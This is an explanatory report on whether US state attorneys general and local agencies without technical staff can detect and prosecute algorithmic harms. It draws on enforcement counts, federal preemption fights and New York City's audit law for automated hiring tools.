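# Can state and local enforcers without technical expertise detect and prosecute algorithmic harms?

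## Who the enforcers are and what they can do

In the United States, state and local officials do most of the enforcement against companies whose automated systems cause algorithmic harms. An algorithmic harm is a loss or wrong to people caused by a system's output or design. The system may be a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice or a program that ranks job applicants. These officials are mostly lawyers and investigators. Few of their offices employ engineers or data scientists, and most doubts about this way of enforcing the law stem from that lack of technical staff.

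### The offices

The state attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on behalf of residents. All fifty states and six territories have an AG or equivalent office, according to law professor Danielle Citron's *The privacy policymaking of state attorneys general*. Voters elect the great majority of AGs. Consumer protection is usually one of many divisions in the office, alongside those that defend the state in court and handle criminal appeals.

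A state privacy agency has a narrower job. It writes and enforces rules on personal data. The leading example is the California Privacy Protection Agency. Its rules on automated decisions require a business to assess privacy risks before it uses an automated tool for a significant decision, and to answer a consumer's opt-out request within 15 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary in *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026). In other states, the AG normally enforces the privacy statute.

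Sector regulators each supervise one industry. A state insurance commissioner, for instance, licenses insurers and can examine their records without first suspecting a violation, a power that AGs generally lack. A city consumer office licenses some local trades, mediates complaints and enforces city ordinances. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's law on automated hiring tools.

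A single national regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration, sets one standard for new drugs, keeps its specialists in one place and decides before a drug goes on sale. Under decentralized enforcement, dozens of offices apply different state statutes, decide separately what to pursue and mostly act after the harm. Each office then needs knowledge that a national agency would have to acquire only once. But if one office declines to act, another still can. Offices can also pool their work in a joint investigation, lawsuit or settlement, known as a multistate action. The law firm Benesch, in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), warns its clients that such coalitions combine liability across states and can force a company to change its practices nationwide. It also points out that federal authority over AI is split among agencies that cover separate sectors, so AGs are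 not standing in for a unified federal regulator.

### From complaint to court order

Cases commonly start with complaints from residents. Staff look for a pattern or for one complaint serious enough to pursue alone. Every AG accepts complaints, but few people think to send one, as the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) observes in *Data Defenders*. Cases can also start with press reports or tips from other offices.

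If the office decides to look further, it can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), a legal order to hand over documents, data or answers before any lawsuit is filed. A private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint, and often has to survive a motion to dismiss, before seeing the company's files. An AG can read them before deciding whether there is a case, though the company may ask a court to narrow the demand. AGs can also compel testimony. CIDs are very useful to an office without engineers because they give it access to the test results and internal warnings of the people who built the system, but someone in the office has to know which records to ask for.

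The office then sues or negotiates. Many cases end in a settlement, which may be a consent decree, an agreement that a judge enters as a court order so that breaking it can bring sanctions for contempt. Agreements made outside court are harder to enforce. Citron found that AGs relied too much on weak informal agreements in privacy cases and were reluctant to publish closing letters, which tell a company and its competitors that a practice was lawful.

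Penalties usually run per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a person into a realistic nude image, sets the figure at $500,000.

The money enforcers win is often less important than the changes a company agrees to make. After a data breach at the insurer Premera Blue Cross exposed the records of millions of people, 30 AGs investigated together, led by Washington State's. Frazier recounts that the company paid the states $10 million and accepted a consent decree requiring stricter security controls. Washington received the largest share and planned to spend it on further privacy enforcement.

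The last step is monitoring, in which the company may have to file reports or pay an outside assessor to check its compliance. This step may be the hardest for a generalist office when the system is automated, because the developer can retrain or replace the model while the decree is still in force, and a system that complied at first may stop complying within months.

### Deception and unfairness

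Most of these cases rest on a state's unfair and deceptive practices (UDAP) law, a consumer protection statute that bans misleading or unfair business conduct in general terms. Many states modeled theirs on Section 5 of the act that governs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

Under Section 5, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does (Arnold & Porter, a law firm, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2026). Texas applied its own version of this law to Pieces, a company whose AI tool summarized patients' records for at least four major hospitals in the state. The AG alleged that the tool was far less accurate than advertised, which the state could plead without explaining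 why the model made mistakes. The September 2024 settlement required Pieces to update its accuracy estimates and make sure hospital staff knew the tool's limits (Frazier, *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?*, 2025).

A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under the test that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Some states follow this test, some state courts still use an older, looser one that asks whether a practice offends public policy or is unethical or oppressive, and some state statutes cover little beyond deception. A companion chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm could be unfair even if its maker never advertised it as safe.

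UDAP laws cover AI because they govern what a business does to a consumer, whatever tool it uses. Frazier calls them "technology agnostic". The attorneys general of California, Massachusetts and Connecticut have each published guidance telling companies that existing law covers AI. But UDAP laws protect people mainly as consumers, so a rejected job applicant will more often depend on civil rights law. In many settings, civil rights law also forbids disparate impact, where a rule or tool that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group.

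### Two kinds of algorithmic harm

Some harms are individually visible, meaning that the victim or the victim's family can see the harm and attribute it to a system. Alston & Bird describes the case of a 14-year-old who formed an intense relationship with a companion chatbot and later died. The family sued the developer in 2024 and settled in January 2026. Proving that the chatbot caused the death is a separate problem, but the family knew which product the child had used and could connect it with the death without running an analysis.

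Other harms affect groups and show only when someone compares many people's outcomes. Suppose an employer's screening software passes 60 of every 100 men who apply and 36 of every 100 women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6. At the men's rate, 24 more women in every 100 would have passed. A rejected woman cannot tell whether she is one of the 24, because the software also rejects 40 of every 100 men and her rejection looks the same as theirs.

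The difference affects nearly every step an enforcer takes. A visible harm can lead to a complaint, and one person's records may be enough to build a case. A group-level harm may lead to no complaint, and the evidence for it is a table of outcomes that usually only the company or its customer holds. Some cases are mixed. A doctor could have caught one faulty summary from the Pieces tool, but checking the advertised error rate would have required a large number of summaries.

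### Federal attempts to override state law

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. It has passed narrow laws, such as the Take It Down Act on nonconsensual intimate images, and left the rest mostly to existing statutes and the states. By late 2025 legislators had introduced AI bills in all fifty states and passed laws in at least 38, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. Most of these laws cover a particular use, such as companion chatbots, deepfakes, personalized prices or automated decisions about jobs and housing.

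The federal government has tried several times to override these laws through preemption, the constitutional principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, but the Senate struck it out on July 1 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

President Trump then directed the Justice Department to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, in Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and to deny the states on that list part of their federal broadband money. He also told the FTC to explain when its own statute overrides state law. The order makes an exception for child safety laws only in the legislation the White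 House was to propose to Congress and does not stop the task force from challenging them, although Alston & Bird describes the order as making exceptions for such laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the effects so far have been indirect. The Commerce Department missed its deadline, but the threat to broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In April the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notice to consumers. The state had already delayed the original law, so it is unclear how much the suit contributed.

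The department also backed xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge declined to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's summary in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling leaves the free speech question for later, and xAI has appealed.

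In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI and deception. The agency argues that users expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company that quietly adjusts the answers to avoid a disparate impact may be deceiving them. A state law that pushes companies to do so would then be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026). Arnold & Porter expects states to reply that there is no conflict if a company can obey an anti-discrimination law and tell its users so. The FTC could answer that such laws still stand as an obstacle to federal purposes, because these adjustments are hard to disclose fully. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that the agency has any power to preempt state law. No court has tested the theory, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

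Congress could settle the matter by statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties and deals with catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about such risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for the businesses that use AI, and protections for minors. State AGs could opt in to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan is one of the bill's two lead sponsors, and her fellow Democrats take over the House in January. In November she called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or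 Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

None of these measures would take away an AG's ordinary UDAP powers. The pressure has been heaviest on laws like Colorado's, which hold companies responsible for differences in outcomes between groups. If the FTC's theory prevailed, states would lose authority mainly over group-level harm, where they already have the most trouble finding cases.

### Nimble or out of their depth

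Citron makes the fullest case for AGs as enforcers. She sent public records requests to offices around the country, most of which answered, and interviewed AGs from four states and current or former staff from thirteen. She found that AGs were already arguing in the 1990s that consumer law required fair handling of personal data, while the FTC still favored self-regulation. She thinks AGs moved faster because they have short chains of command, with no fellow commissioners to persuade, and because they are close to their constituents, whose worries matter to officials who often want higher office. Frazier extends the argument to AI, writing that general laws punish injury without restricting research. He thinks legislators would do better to pay for technical capacity in AG offices than to write new laws for a technology that changes weekly.

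Citron's evidence is a limited guide to AI. Part of it is officials' own account of their work. It also concerns privacy, where breach notification laws require companies to report many of the worst incidents. Most states impose no comparable duty on an employer whose software screens out women, so a good record on data breaches may be weak evidence of how well enforcers can detect group-level harm.

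The opposing view is that these offices cannot tell a risky product from one that is merely new. Frazier raises this doubt about the regulators who would enforce new AI statutes, who he says may lack the technical knowledge and may over-regulate, denying consumers useful products. He does not direct it at AGs applying general law, but he also says that many AG offices lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI, so the doubt seems to apply to them too. The incentives that make AGs quick to act could make the problem worse. An elected official with a broad statute and no engineer on staff might sue over a product that looks alarming but does little damage, or ignore a dull scoring tool that does a lot of harm.

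How much a lack of technical expertise matters depends on the legal test. To prove deception, an office needs the company's claim and evidence of how the product performed, which lawyers have long gathered for other goods. Proving disparate impact takes outcome data and fairly simple statistics. Unfairness is harder to prove without technical expertise, because the office has to weigh the injury against the product's benefits. If a chatbot has harmed a few users out of several million, someone must estimate how often that happens and determine whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

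## What state enforcers have brought so far

If offices without engineers struggle most with cases that require comparing many people's outcomes, they should have brought many deception cases and few bias cases. The broadest recent count is in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026). The law firm, which defends companies against AGs, counted 307 enforcement activities by AGs and state privacy agencies from 2020 to April 2026, of which 203 concern privacy, 68 cybersecurity and 36 AI.

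### The AI activities

The firm places each activity in one of the three categories and attaches one or more tags to it. The 36 AI activities carry 83 tags. The most common are AI governance (17), unfair or deceptive AI practices (13) and transparency (12), followed by AI-enabled fraud and synthetic media such as deepfakes (11 each). Chatbots have six, algorithmic bias four and automated decision-making three. One activity can carry both of the last two tags, so those seven uses cover between four and seven activities. The true number could be slightly higher, because the firm puts 16 activities under the heading that contains the bias tag but lists only 12 tags there.

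It could also be lower, because "activity" is a loose term. Of the 307 activities, 259 are investigations, lawsuits or settlements, and the other 48 are industry-wide sweeps or published statements of what an office intends to enforce. Of the 12 AI activities in the first four months of 2026, eight were guidance, advisories or letters, and only four targeted a company. The firm does not give the type of each bias entry. The AGs of California, Oregon and New Jersey have issued guidance on algorithmic bias, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), so some of the four bias entries may not be cases.

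### Growth and coalitions

Total activity rose from 31 in 2022 to 65 in 2024, then grew 52% to 99 in 2025. At the pace of early 2026, that year would end with about 130. The firm left out 37 robocall actions that North Carolina filed on a single day in August 2025 because they would have distorted the trend. With them, the 2025 figure would be 136, more than double that of 2024. There was only one AI activity before 2024, followed by nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. Most AI activities are therefore too recent to have produced many finished lawsuits.

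Seventy-seven activities, or 25%, involve five or more states, and their yearly number rose from three in 2020 to 31 in 2025. The firm notes that the three largest coalitions, with 57, 42 and 36 states and territories, all concern AI. This comparison makes the AI work look larger than it is. The coalition of 42 wrote a letter to Congress. The 57 is probably an error, because that entry is an action against a chatbot provider on January 8, 2026, with Kentucky as the lead state, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes a suit that Kentucky filed alone that day.

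Joint letters were also a large part of what AGs did about AI in 2025. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) lists one from 44 AGs about chatbots and children, one from 47 about deepfake pornography, and one from 42 that demanded safety testing from 13 technology companies. An office can sign a letter with very little effort and without analyzing a system.

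### What companies paid

Companies paid a total of $5.52 billion in 63 of the 259 investigations and actions. The average payment was $87.5 million but the median was $1.2 million, because 12 settlements of at least $40 million account for 96% of the money. The other 51 settlements add up to $195.8 million, with a median of $530,000. Weaver and colleagues report that Texas alone secured $1.375 billion from Google over data privacy and $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition data, which together would be about half of the $5.52 billion.

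Settlement amounts since April 2026 have been similarly lopsided. In August, 51 AGs announced a proposed settlement with Meta worth about three times Troutman's total (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). It still needed court approval. In October, the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million because its app did not let customers opt out of the sale of their data, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

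The payment data have gaps, so the medians are best read as rough guides. For January to April 2026, the firm lists two payments totaling $560,000. Yet the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on April 21 that the gaming platform Roblox would pay the state $12.2 million. The firm's commentary mentions a settlement of that size in Alabama, but its list of actions shows no payment for it. West Virginia and Nevada also settled with Roblox that month, bringing the total for the three settlements to $35.8 million (Insurance Journal, *Roblox Settles With Three States For $35.8 Million Over Child Safety*, 2026). Adding them would raise the sum of the non-giant payments by 18%.

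### What the count leaves out

The firm lists the remaining 196 investigations and actions, 76% of the total, as "no payment". It takes this as a sign that good compliance and early cooperation with an AG affect how a case ends, but its data cannot support that conclusion. The firm records when an action began and what the company paid, but not when the action closed, so a lawsuit still in court looks the same as one an office dropped. For example, the firm lists Kentucky's chatbot suit as "no payment", but the state had filed it less than four months before the count ended.

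The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Regulatory Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes how the firm's lawyers used AI to collect and organize the public record of state enforcement, which they use to narrow CIDs and to check a proposed settlement against earlier ones. A firm that sells this service gains from calling enforcement a "wave" and from counting guidance as part of it. That bias would tend to inflate the number of AI cases, so it does not explain why so few concern discrimination.

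A more serious problem is that much enforcement never becomes public. Some AGs send a company a cure notice, which gives it time to fix a violation before the state sues. Others only send letters asking questions. If an office suspects that a scoring tool is biased but closes the file because it can't prove it, there is usually no public record. A count of four bias activities could therefore mean that there is little algorithmic discrimination for states to pursue, that there is plenty but they fail to notice it, or that they notice it but fail to prove it.

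### Two other counts

Two nonprofits have counted state enforcement actions in different ways, and neither found many group-level cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) used the most transparent method in its study of 2020 to 2024. According to Bernstein and Frascella's *State Attorneys General & Privacy*, EPIC read the press releases of all 56 attorney general offices, asked court clerks for missing documents, and sent each office a draft list to correct. It left out actions by other state agencies and anything the offices had not made public.

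EPIC counted 2,328 actions when it included letters and investigations and counted each state's part in each action separately, 222 when it counted each case or settlement once, and 162 when it counted similar suits against the same company as one. The algorithms category has 58 actions by the broadest measure but only six cases by either of the others. The broadest measure is so much higher because 50 states joined one settlement with ACI, a payments company, over an automated error, and each state was counted separately.

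Besides ACI, the other five cases are Pennsylvania's over an Equifax coding error that lowered people's credit scores, Vermont's against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, Texas's against Pieces, and two that Massachusetts brought over tenant-screening software, against Buildium and Tenant Turner. All six cases relied on consumer protection law. Massachusetts also invoked civil rights law in its two cases, which makes them the most likely examples of group-level harm.

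The category would be much larger if EPIC had defined it more broadly. EPIC classifies suits over social media feeds as platform governance, although software chooses what appears in a feed. These include 13 suits against Meta over Instagram and 19 against TikTok over addictive feeds. It classifies the cases against RealPage, which allegedly helped landlords fix rents through an algorithm, as antitrust. State suits involving algorithms are thus fairly common, but suits over systems that score or sort people are rare.

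*U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025* (Francis, Hales and colleagues, 2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, looks more narrowly at public actions under comprehensive privacy laws, the statutes in 19 states that give consumers general rights over their personal data. It counts 15 new actions in 2025, while the previous review had found only three in all. Five of the 15 are Texas suits against television makers over software that records what people watch. A stricter count would exclude those five, leaving ten, because the complaints make no claim under the privacy law and only warn in a footnote that Texas would add one if the companies did not fix the problem.

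| Count | Period | What it includes | Total | Cases on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troutman Pepper Locke | 2020 to April 2026 | Investigations, suits, settlements, sweeps and guidance on privacy, security and AI | 307 | 36 on AI; four tagged bias, three automated decisions |
| Bernstein and Frascella | 2020 to 2024 | Public AG cases and settlements with companies | 222 | 6 |
| Francis and colleagues | 2025 | Public actions under comprehensive privacy laws | 15 | None over unequal outcomes between groups |

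The totals cannot be added or compared directly because the counts overlap and use different units. Bias cases are rare in both EPIC's and Troutman's counts, though, and that agreement carries some weight because EPIC campaigns for stronger enforcement and Troutman defends the companies that face it.

### Broken promises and missing group-level cases

The 15 privacy actions show what an office can do without technical staff. California settled with the health publisher Healthline for $1.55 million, partly because a banner on its website appeared to switch off advertising cookies but did not. Connecticut fined TicketNetwork $85,000 over an unreadable privacy notice and broken tools for exercising privacy rights. An investigator can test an opt-out by clicking on it, and if it is broken, the violation is the difference between what the company offered and what it did.

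Child safety suits often rely on a similar argument. Francis and colleagues describe cases in which AGs in five states accused social media and gaming companies of calling their services safe while knowing of serious risks to children. Families can see the injuries, and the argument rests mostly on what the company said publicly and what it knew internally.

States can still act on a harm that is hidden from the people it affects. General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to settle allegations that it had sold data on people's driving to brokers, who passed it to insurers that used it in part to set rates (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *GM to pay $220M for sharing drivers' private data*). A driver whose premium went up might never have learned why, but the states could build their case on the sale of the data without showing that the insurers' pricing was unfair.

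Cases about unequal outcomes offer no such shortcut. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its use of AI in lending and other practices. DLA Piper calls it one of the first state enforcement actions over an algorithm with an allegedly discriminatory impact. The office's announcement lists two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator, but no engineer. This suggests that a generalist team can bring such a case, though outside experts may have helped, and one settlement doesn't show how many similar lenders went unexamined.

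Algorithmic harm probably does occur. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) searched legal databases and the web for American civil actions that alleged discrimination by an algorithm, and found 15 up to May 2025. Private plaintiffs or federal agencies brought most of the cases it describes. Rental applicants in Massachusetts settled with SafeRent, whose screening scores allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled with iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. New York's state financial regulator investigated alleged gender bias in the screening of Apple Card applicants. Still, 15 is a small number for the whole country, especially as one of the cases dates from 2007, so private lawyers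 and federal agencies with far more specialists have not found many either.

It is harder to tell whether AGs mostly fail to notice these harms or mostly fail to prove them. Only three of the about 55 public letters and investigations on EPIC's list concerned algorithms. This is weak evidence that offices seldom open such inquiries in the first place, since there may be confidential ones that the list omits. One of the three was a letter from New York's AG to Madison Square Garden, which had used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing the company. The AG warned that such software may be biased against women and people of color. But the AG learned of the practice from press reports about lawyers who had been turned away and knew what had happened to them.

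State enforcers have their strongest record in cases where a family can see the injury, or where a lawyer can compare a company's conduct with its promises or legal duties. Attorneys general have seldom acted when the only sign of wrongdoing was a statistical difference in outcomes between groups.

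## Why complaints miss algorithmic harms, and what happened in New York City

Offices that wait for complaints seldom hear about a biased scoring tool, because the people it wrongly rejects can rarely tell that anything went wrong. In 2021 the New York City Council passed a law meant to give job applicants that knowledge. Academic researchers and state auditors have since studied the law closely, so there is good evidence of how a generalist office handled a group-level harm it had a duty to police.

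### From harm to complaint

An office receives a complaint about an automated tool only if the tool harms someone and that person learns that a tool took part in the decision, suspects that it was at fault, knows which office to tell, and files. Some people drop out at each step, and the losses compound, so few of the people harmed complain.

Suppose that hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants. If 30% of them learn that the employer used it, and 10% of those suspect it was at fault, 300 people have a suspicion to report. If 20% of the 300 know where to report it, and 25% of those 60 people do so, the office receives 15 complaints, one for every 667 people harmed. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why improving any one of them would add few complaints. Doubling one would bring the total to 30, and doubling all four would bring it to 240, which is still only 2.4%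 of the people harmed.

The 15 complaints would also be hard to interpret, because applicants who lost out fairly can suspect the software too. If there were 90,000 of them and they complained at the same rate, they would send another 135 complaints. Nine in ten of the office's 150 files would then come from people the software had judged correctly, and no single file would show whether its sender was one of them. To find out, an investigator would need the outcomes of all 100,000 applicants.

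When a harm is visible, as when a mother finds a chatbot's advice on self-harm on her son's phone, she has only to complete the last two steps, finding the right office and writing to it. These can still be obstacles, but consumer offices have dealt with them for decades.

### Who complains

Even people who know that a company has cheated them often don't report it to the government. Keith Anderson of the FTC's Bureau of Economics analyzed surveys of fraud victims from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family or friends in about 45% of cases, according to Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies*. The share who complained to a government office is probably lower, since some victims may have complained only to the seller.

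The people who complain also differ from the people who suffer losses. A neighborhood with few complaints may have few victims, or its victims may not be complaining. To tell which, Raval (2020), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared the zip codes of victims and complainants for companies that law enforcers had already pursued. Relative to the number of victims, complaint rates were much lower in heavily minority areas. In the 2018 version of the study, heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain and heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely, according to Consumer Action's *New report* (2018).

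Raval studied fraud and compared areas, not individuals, so the figures may not carry over to hiring. If they do, an office that enforces anti-discrimination law and chooses its targets by counting complaints would tend to overlook the communities where a racially biased tool does the most damage. Publicizing where to complain might not help much, because Raval found evidence against the idea that victims in minority areas stay silent for lack of information.

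Easier forms do bring in more complaints. Grosz and Raval (2023), in *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice*, found that complaints to the FTC rose by 40% when it modernized its complaint website, mostly because more of the people who started a complaint finished it. They compared complaints just before and after the change, so the new site is the most likely cause. The added complaints were less likely to report a loss of money, and it is unclear whether they came from groups that had seldom complained before. An easier form only helps people who already want to complain. In the hiring example, a 40% rise would turn 15 complaints into 21.

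### What New York City required of employers

Local Law 144 of 2021 was meant to fix the earlier steps, at which an applicant learns of the tool and has some reason to suspect it. The council passed it on November 10, 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned in December (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, 2021). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) was responsible for writing and enforcing the rules. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays.

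The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, classify or rank people, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the three conditions an employer must meet to use such a tool for a job in the city. An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. These duties fall on the employer, not on the software's vendor, which may be outside the city's reach.

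Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. According to *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so one continuous violation can cost at most $547,500 a year. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer that left many candidates uninformed could owe more.

The notice tells an applicant that a tool is in use, and the posted audit could give the applicant a reason to suspect the tool. The applicant could then avoid the employer, ask for another selection process or complain. But Local Law 144 sets no limit on how unequal the results may be, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool whose audit shows a strong disparity, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP's own job is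 to check that the audits, postings and notices exist and meet the rules, and much of that work does not require an engineer.

### How an audit measures bias

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 84 of 400 Black applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

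Some tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then divides the shares in the same way.

Readers of an audit usually compare the ratio with 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule. Under this federal guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination, and it works badly for small groups. If 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman would raise it to 1. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum.

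### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About four months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. For their paper, *Null Compliance*, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and asked the employers to correct any errors. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with an opening in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

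The study does not support the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer may have no posted audit for many reasons. It may use no automated tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may have done the audit and kept the results private, or posted them where the students did not look. It may also send its notices by email. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but nobody outside the company can tell whether missing evidence of compliance is a violation, a situation the researchers call null compliance. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that visibly comply, but not the ones that break the law.

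Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. Under DCWP's rules, software "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgment. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

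Some audits may be missing because the law led employers to stop using the tools. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but no longer used them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that avoided the tools although nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since the people who replaced the software may be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish figures on their decisions.

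Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination suit, which may cost far more than the fine for posting nothing. The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. The researchers could not tell whether most tools are fair by this measure or employers publish mainly the favorable audits.

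The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the findings may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to people who apply. Even so, their experience is a fair guide to what an ordinary applicant could learn. They clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit, and often found neither. Several supposed notices were statements that the company did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone.

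### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, is the largest study of the audits themselves. Between July 2023 and November 2024, the team spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. DCWP keeps no public collection, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one. The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all such software.

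Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audits are inadequate as evaluations of bias. A major reason is that many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 108 of 400 women, and rejects another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.27/0.30 = 0.90. If all 200 were women, their selection rate would fall to 108/600 = 18% and the ratio to 0.60. If all 200 were men, women would be the more selected group, and the ratio for men would be about 0.93. DCWP's rules forbid auditors to infer the missing data, so a summary can report only the number of people in the unknown category. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing data, they found that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

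The audits may also measure the wrong thing. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews the top 100 and 80 of them are men, then 8% of men and 2% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25 that the published audit would not show.

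DCWP also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, so the combined results can hide one employer's disparity. If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data instead. The department's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where it came from.

An investigator without technical training can check whether an audit is on the website and less than a year old. It takes more knowledge to notice that a ratio of 0.90 was calculated without a large group of applicants or with an unsuitable cutoff.

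### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an examination of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest published summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains if employers fear enforcement. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers and has a similar interest, published a second summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The two agree on the main findings, and DLA Piper reports that the auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

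The auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general information line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. Neither summary gives the number of calls, so the percentage may be based on only a few. If the percentage is roughly right, and all 15 complainants in the earlier example had phoned 311, about four of their complaints would have reached DCWP. Those might still have been hard to find later, because the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

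DCWP's guide creates another obstacle because it says a complaint should include the name and type of the tool. An applicant who received no notice will rarely know either, even though the missing notice may be the violation they want to report.

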